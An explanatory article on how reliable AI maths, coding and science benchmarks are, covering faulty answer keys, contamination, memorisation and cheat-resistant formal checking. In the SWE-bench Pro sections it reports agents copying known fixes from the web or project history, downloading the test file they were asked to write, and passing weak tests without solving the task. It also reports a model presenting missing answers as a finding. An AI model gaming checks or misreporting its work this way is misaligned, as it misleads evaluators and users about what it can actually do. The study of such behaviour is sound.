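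But the model had changed as well. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology. To separate the effect of the budget from that of the new version, someone would have to run the December model at Epoch's settings.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It commissioned and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problem statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

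*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied, reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. The economist Paul Romer was not satisfied with the holdout and argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* for testing o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. A holdout with problem statements the developer has seen does not meet that standard, because the developer can work out the answers or write similar problems for training.

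OpenAI's access made contamination possible, but it isn't evidence that contamination happened. Tier 4 allows a rough check, because OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs in October 2025. It solved five of Epoch's 20 (25%) and three of OpenAI's 28 (11%). If access had inflated the score, the rate should be higher on OpenAI's 28, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

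The same experiment shows that a Tier 4 score depends partly on luck. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same. Epoch called GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think statistically insignificant.

Epoch AI kept sole ownership of a later benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It sells access to the programs that check the answers and lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

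### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and on 12 June Epoch released version 2. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the totals:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
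| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems were 42% of the benchmark. Earlier human reviews had suggested that about one in 20 problems needed correction, according to Digital Applied. Checking such problems is nearly as hard as solving them, and few people could redo a calculation that took a specialist days.

In January 2026, Epoch found two kinds of fault in Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one problem was wrong, so GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 received no credit for correct answers. Another problem was misstated. Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, but only two solved the corrected version, so fixing a problem doesn't necessarily raise every model's score.

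All scores rose after the June audit and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The most striking rise was for GPT-5.5 at its extra-high effort setting, which scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, according to Digital Applied. Those figures come from secondary leaderboards and press reports about two months apart, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

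The corrections could explain about 23 points of a 37-point rise if all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private and the model had failed every one in its faulty form. The model scored 35.4% on the 48 private problems of version 1, which is 17 correct answers. Under these assumptions, all 17 came from the 29 sound problems, a rate of 59%. At that rate, it would solve seven of the twelve corrected problems and finish with 24 of the 41 private problems in version 2, again 59%. Its actual score on version 2 was 72.5%, which is 29 or 30 correct answers.

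On these assumptions, the audit accounts for about 23 of the 37 points. It could account for nearly all of them only if the model had solved all twelve corrected problems. The remaining 14 points may come from chance (the standard error is about 7 points on a set this small), a difference in set-up, or the corrected problems being easy. Most of the rise probably came from changes to the test, since the model was the same.

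The audit also casts doubt on earlier impressions that models were near the limit of their ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted nine private Tier 4 problems, or 19%, that any model had ever solved. Up to 19 of the other 39 may have been faulty, so the unsolved problems were not necessarily all too hard for current models. If all 19 were faulty, a model that solved every sound problem and got no credit on the faulty ones would have scored about 60%, and a plateau at that score could have been mistaken for a limit on the model's ability.

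Rankings moved less than scores because the faults affected every model. If a share f of the problems have answer keys that no correct solution can match, a model that solves a share s of the sound problems will score about

(1 − f) × s

With f at 0.4, models that solve 80% and 60% of the sound problems score 48% and 36%. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, which makes close models harder to tell apart. Faulty tests can also shrink the gaps between models on code benchmarks. Omni-Judge's errors on Omni-MATH, however, changed the ranking because they affected some models more than others.

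By June 2026, FrontierMath was close to saturation. Digital Applied lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, effectively a tie. On Tier 4, Fable 5 led by 88% to 78%, a difference of four problems. Google's AI co-mathematician had earlier scored 48% on the old Tier 4, but without the compute caps that applied to the other models.

### From answers to proofs

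Even a perfect answer key can't show whether the argument behind an answer was sound. *Proof or Bluff?* tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and found that those with strong results on final-answer contests failed when they had to write full proofs.

That was true of models from early 2025. That July, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI earned 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest that requires full proofs. MiniMax M3's similar score on the 2026 USA olympiad was also based on graded proofs.

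Olympiad problems have known solutions and are designed to take a few hours. First Proof, a project by a group of research mathematicians, uses questions from its contributors' own work. They had solved the questions but not published the solutions, so the answers weren't available to train on.

The organisers ran the pilot round loosely in February 2026, posting ten problems and giving AI companies and the public a week to solve them. AI systems together solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS, but some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much mathematicians had guided the AI. OpenAI acknowledged that, for some problems, people had selected the best of a few attempts to submit. Such a result is closer to pass@k than to pass@1, with an expert acting as the oracle that picks out a correct attempt.

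*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes the second round, in June, which was a controlled test of four systems on ten new problems. The organisers accepted only publicly available models and ran the systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and with no human help. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

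Two or three referees graded each submission using the categories of a mathematics journal. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tabulates the decisions. A harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University passed on six problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and a UCLA system on five each, and a Princeton system on one.

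Other accounts of the same round give slightly different scores. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the Zurich and Aarhus harness "six or seven" and GPT-5.5 Pro "four to five", because it was borderline whether some answers needed only minor revisions. Referees could also disagree about the same proof. On a problem in combinatorial topology, two referees of the UCLA system's proof asked for minor revisions and the third asked for major ones. With ten problems, one such decision changes a score by ten percentage points.

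### Nine problems for $1,888, seven for $36

The third batch tested five systems in October 2026 on ten new problems, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human input. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymised solutions, according to First Proof (2026). They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution with 0.5 or more counted as correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system:

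| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and two others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, run directly | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil, the successor to the Zurich and Aarhus entry in June, cost $1,888, while running GPT-6 Astra directly cost $36. The harness solved two more problems at 52 times the cost, or about $926 for each extra problem. First Proof warns that costs like these could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

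ProofCouncil can use a pro version of GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google, so it adds other models as well as computation, and the two results are not points on one model's budget curve. MerLean, which also put a harness around GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model run directly. Humanize, the only system with an open-weight model, spent about $2,000 and solved no problems. The reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

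The gap between nine and seven could be due to chance, like the two-problem gain from budget forcing on AIME 2024. But ProofCouncil's predecessor also beat OpenAI's model in June, which makes a real advantage more plausible.

By First Proof's count, the harness and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The harness's cost fell from $3,200 and the OpenAI model's from $117. The models were newer, but the problems and the marking rule had changed too. Running GPT-5.5 Pro on the October problems would show how much of the gain came from better models.

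The negative marks are meant to discourage bluffing. If a wrong proof scores −1, a right one 1 and no proof 0, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege declined to submit on five problems, and three of the five proofs it did submit were correct. The table counts withheld and wrong proofs alike as unsolved, though the difference would matter to someone who has to check every proof they receive.

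Correct proofs often had inadequate citations or poor exposition. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses received a negative average score for exposition.

*Continual Graph Memory* later tested its own harness, Ansatz, on both sets of problems without web access. Ansatz solved eight of the June problems in a first pass that used 584 million tokens. It then used another 338 million on the remaining two and solved one. On the October problems, with GPT-6 Astra as its working model, it solved nine. Its October result is not equivalent to ProofCouncil's nine, because a language model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published ones and did not review the proofs. A correct conclusion with a flawed argument could therefore earn credit, as on AIME.

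An AI can't safely replace experts in refereeing its own proofs either. In one variant of Ansatz, the agents that proposed each step also reviewed it, and they rejected 3 of 831 steps. A fresh AI reviewer examined 206 of the accepted steps and rejected 20. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs, likewise found that some of the AI judges are too generous.

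### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a proof spells out every step. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so no referee has to judge whether the proof is correct. Adamczewski and Bloom use Lean in *FrontierMath Erdős* to test models on problems that nobody had solved.

The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A human solution would have to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and the model must prove the statement or its negation. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000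 mathematics papers.

Because a model may try to cheat, a program called Comparator compiles the submission in a sealed environment and confirms that it proves exactly the original statement. It then rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms and replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A model that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial will fail, because every definition in the statement must match the trusted copy.

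In the first results, from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, on graphs that are nearly two-colourable, for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and no longer counted a third success, a disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 left when the real cost reached $300, and an accurate figure might have changed how the model paced its work.

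Further attempts with bigger budgets and other set-ups brought the number of conjectures that Astra had solved at least once to five. The attempts on these five varied a good deal:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solved problems.

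Pass@k scoring counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which usually exaggerates what a user could get. Here, though, Comparator can check whether an attempt is correct without having the answer in advance, so a user with enough money can run many attempts and keep the one that passes. The 3% is still the right figure for comparing models, because the five successes came from unequal budgets and numbers of attempts.

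Astra's 3% on this benchmark and its 70% on First Proof's third batch measure different things. First Proof's problems all had a known proof of at most 12 pages. An Erdős problem may need a much longer argument or an idea that nobody has had, and in principle it may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. First Proof also accepts ordinary mathematical prose, whereas a model on FrontierMath Erdős has to complete a formal proof within a spending limit.

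That extra work can be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it depended on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore fail because it has no argument, or because it has one but cannot formalise it for $300.

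Referees avoid this drawback and can also judge whether a proof is readable, credits earlier work or contains a new idea. But refereeing is slow to scale because every new system needs fresh reviews. In June, thirty referees handled 39 submissions. Lean can check a new model's proofs with little effort, and its results have no borderline category like "minor revisions".

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from Google DeepMind's open library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which an AI pipeline had written. The same issue arose in October 2026, when OpenAI released proofs covering 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them and noted that people still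 had to match the formal statements to the original problems.

That release also solved many of the Erdős conjectures. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The models Epoch had tested by then could not have learned the solutions, because their training data ended no later than June 2026. Future models may well learn them, but Epoch can leave out every problem solved before a model's training cutoff.

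The problems left after such filtering tend to be harder. GPT-6 Astra's two successes are among the 17, so it solved none of the other 51. A later model that solved 3% of those 51 would have done better than Astra, even though the two published scores would look the same.

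## Code graded by tests (SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench)

For the programming benchmark *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded the date of each contest. Testers can use these dates to limit scoring to problems newer than a model's training data. If the developer hasn't published a training cutoff, testers use the model's release date instead.

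SWE-bench asks a model to resolve a real problem in a public software project that the project's programmers have already fixed. Those fixes are online, so a model may have trained on them, and SWE-bench lacks LiveCodeBench's protection against this. But its tasks are much more like a programmer's job. Both benchmarks run the model's code against hidden tests, so flaws in the tests make the scores less reliable.

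### Contest problems with a date

A contest problem describes a task and gives a few sample inputs with their outputs. The model must write a program that produces the right output on every hidden test (about 17 per problem on average). Jain and colleagues measured pass@1 from ten attempts at each problem. They left out problems with several acceptable answers, because comparing outputs would mark some correct programs wrong.

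The dates revealed contamination in DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which the company released in the autumn of 2023. The model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September. A fall that steep can't be chance, even with only about 18 LeetCode problems a month. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall over the same months, so the later problems weren't simply harder. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder problems were fairly stable, which suggests that its training data included LeetCode solutions in particular.

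Other cases are less clear. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the problems are spread evenly over the months, the standard error of this 8.2-point drop is a little over 4 points, so the drop is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Comparing scores on two benchmarks can show whether a developer has trained a model narrowly on one style of question, which the filter can't do because it only removes problems that the model could have seen. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that many fine-tuned open models had overfitted to HumanEval's short, isolated exercises.

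Date filtering also shrinks the test. Keeping only problems from September 2023 onward left 349 of the 511, and fewer remain for each newer model unless someone keeps adding contests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy evaluation.

### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task pairs a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, then edits the files without seeing the tests.

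OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that two sets of tests grade a model's patch. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. Suppose a sorting function crashes on an empty list. A FAIL_TO_PASS test would give it an empty list, and PASS_TO_PASS tests would give it ordinary lists. A model that made the function always return an empty list would pass the first test but fail the others, so it would get no credit.

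Programmers usually write such tests to check their own change, and may not consider whether a different solution would pass. Some of SWE-bench's tests were therefore too specific. Some issues were also too vague to solve without more information. To remove these tasks, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

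### What the 2026 audit found

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model announcements, but progress slowed. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault they reported.

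| Result of the review | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow (they require details the task doesn't mention) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide (they check for functions the task doesn't ask for) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious fault | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to add type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, to the diagrams Pylint draws of a program. The programmer who fixed the issue happened to write a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. A fix that draws correct diagrams but gives the helper a different name fails with an import error before any test of the diagrams can run.

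One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

In total, 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had a serious fault. This rate doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 tended to fail, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Their tests accept at least one solution, since o3 solved those problems reliably, but some may also accept wrong solutions, which would not show up in a sample of failures.

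### Remembering what the task leaves out

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A score that high on all 500 problems requires passing at least about 60 of the 82. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong model may sometimes guess a name like get_annotation from the project's naming conventions, or may have memorized it.

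OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task never explicitly asks for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1, a detail found in the release notes, and that it would implement the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memorising that many tasks would therefore be enough to produce the rise, though this doesn't prove that memorisation caused it.

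OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized material. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details from the model being tested. GPT-5 could change its approach after every turn. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the tested model revealed, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

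All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern for valid usernames from a Django fix when given only the task's ID. When GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django shouldn't query its database if the username is missing, it returned the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

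The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment from the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix deleted that comment, so it was part of the old code that every model receives when it attempts the task. The quote shows that Opus had memorized some of Astropy's source, but not that it had memorized the fix. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the probe establishes exposure but doesn't measure how much that exposure raised any score.

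Having memorized the original fix helps a model most on tasks with faulty tests. When an issue is clear and its tests are fair, a strong model can find a repair whether or not it has seen the original. When the tests require a name that the issue doesn't state, a model can pass only by guessing the name or having memorized it. Suppose two models both solve 95% of the 418 tasks outside the faulty group. On the 82 tasks with faulty tests, the first passes 10% by guessing, and the second, which has memorized some of the fixes, passes 60%. Their overall scores are 81% and 89%, although they are equally good at repairing software.

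OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Epoch runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers. It substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

### SWE-bench Pro had the same faults

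The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and broader. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's contamination probe found fewer and milder cases on it, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The best score on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited this benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code investigated those tasks, and a researcher reviewed their reports and judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, software engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the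 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. This estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

The faults can raise or lower scores. Strict tests and missing requirements cause correct solutions to fail, while tests that check too little let incomplete ones pass. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' in 4.1%.

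Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had measured both kinds of error in May. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

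If those error rates applied equally to every model, one that truly solved a share s of the tasks would score about

0.76 × s + 0.085 × (1 − s)

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. Models that truly solve 60% and 80% of the tasks would score 49% and 62.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13.5, as gaps did on FrontierMath because of faulty answer keys. A model that solved every task would score 76%.

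Datacurve has an interest in the result, its judge could make mistakes, and its 900 runs covered only 30 of the 731 tasks, so they are weak evidence about the rest. But OpenAI's audit supports the general finding. Neither audit explains how models score above 80% on a test that wrongly fails so many correct solutions. Some models may guess the missing details well. A model that submits the original fix will also pass, however narrow the tests are, because they were written for that fix.

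### Passing without solving the problem

An agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps) may be able to look up the original fix even if it hasn't memorized it. Jain's study for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how often this happens. A second AI agent reviewed the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from later versions of the code left in the project's history.

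Jain then removed the history, blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

The 63% figure overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on looking up answers. It retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but sealing off the answers lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without copying a fix. Copying may account for slightly less than 14 points, since the sealed harness also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

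Looking up answers also distorts comparisons between thinking budgets. Jain ran Opus 4.8 at five effort settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| Medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
| High | 83.1% | 79.3% |
| Extra-high | 88.9% | 80.7% |
| Maximum | 91.2% | 82.0% |

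Going from high to maximum effort added 8.1 points in the standard harness but only 2.8 in the sealed one, so about two thirds of the apparent gain depended on access to the web and the project's history. The standard results alone would suggest that longer reasoning still improved scores substantially at the top of the range, when much of the budget may have gone into more persistent searching. Jain also found that models tried such shortcuts more often when instructed to keep working without stopping. The pattern isn't universal, since GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort lost only 3.4 points in the sealed harness.

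Other shortcuts exploit weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined V2, a version of SWE-bench Pro that its makers had spent 404 hours repairing. The audit still found wrong solutions that pass the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One task requires a program that rewrites database queries, but a table listing the 16 queries in the tests is enough to pass. Another requires a security option that rejects untrusted input, but a version that rejects only the two tested inputs passes. These cases show that the tests can be exploited, but not how often models exploit them in an ordinary run. The audit also supplied a fix for each of the 23 tasks and checked it by running the code.

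An agent can get an undeserved pass without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to write seven tests for a piece of software. All seven ran successfully, but the agent put them in a new file when the marking scheme required an existing one. The paper treats this as a mismatch between the task and its marking. Another agent downloaded the project's own version of the test file it was supposed to write, which the paper counts as a real shortcut.

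### Code benchmarks in late 2026

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent models from recalling or looking up the solution. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that Datacurve commissioned from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned, so there is no published fix. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check what the software does and don't require a particular implementation. Agents work without internet access, and each configuration runs the full set four times. According to Datacurve, the tasks are also larger, with reference solutions averaging 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

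Artificial Analysis uses two other code benchmarks in its current index. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 private tasks that require changes to open-source projects. Grading combines tests with a marking scheme that a language model applies, and a solution that fails any essential check gets zero. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent attempts 66 tasks by typing commands, and only tests determine whether it passes. Artificial Analysis runs each task in both benchmarks three times and reports pass@1 for Terminal-Bench.

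Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so small differences in score mean little. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls Astra the clear winner. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 is less than one and a half tasks, and the standard error of either score is about 6 points. Its 20.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much less likely to be noise. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's index of software-engineering benchmarks puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 167 to 164.

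Newer benchmarks aren't necessarily sound either. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch published reviews of four other benchmarks in October 2026 and graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more benchmarks provided too little information for a verdict.

### Does a passing score predict usable work?

Claude Fable 5's scores fall sharply as grading moves from passing tests towards satisfying a client. Anthropic reported 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

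Stricter marking can't fully explain the fall, because the work is also different. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, graphic design, video and audio among the projects, alongside data analysis and web apps. A model could program very well and still fail most of them. Still, 16.1% was a large improvement on the 2.5% the best agent scored when the index was first released, although stronger harnesses accounted for some of the gain.

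In Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that the institute's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would grade an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

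Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. One of Astra's failures involved both kinds of task. It ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A test that checked only whether the experiment's code ran would have missed the mistake. By contrast, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

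Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general benchmark index, met the standard for employees.

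## Expert science questions (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam)

A code benchmark can check a program by running it, but a science benchmark can usually only compare the model's answer with an expert's. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on how its makers chose the questions and checked the answers. GPQA Diamond consists of questions on which experts agreed, whereas Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions on which AI models at the time failed to match the expert's answer, a filter that let in many wrong answer keys.

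### What GPQA's filter guarantees

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject. Two other experts in the subject and three non-experts with similar training in a different field then answered each question. The non-experts could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both experts and at most one non-expert answered correctly.

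Requiring experts to agree on the answer helps catch errors in the answer key. If a key were wrong and two experts guessed at random among the four options, both would match it only one time in 16. A wrong answer could still get through if the question's author and both experts shared the same misconception. The filter also makes Diamond easier for specialists than GPQA as a whole, because it drops questions that experts got wrong.

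The test on non-experts is less reliable. Three people are a small sample, so a question that a non-expert has an even chance of answering would still pass half the time. Half an hour of fruitless searching also doesn't show that an answer isn't online. A language model has been trained on far more of the scientific literature than any of the non-experts has read, and may recall a fact that they couldn't find. The questions have also been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on them.

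With four options, blind guessing scores 25%. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score about

k + (1 − k) / 4

so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only 20% of the answers. Partial knowledge complicates this, because a model that can rule out two options has an even chance on the other two. Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, while another knows 70% and can always rule out two options on the rest. Both score 85%.

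Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. If ten of the 198 questions had wrong keys or no correct option, a perfect model would score about 96%, counting a few lucky matches. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is about 16 wrong answers, and ten faulty questions could account for half of them. The standard error at that score is about 2 points, so GPQA Diamond can no longer rank the leading models, although models' scores still differ clearly under a tight token limit. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, no longer regards a good GPQA score as a strong sign of progress.

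### How to collect wrong answers by accident

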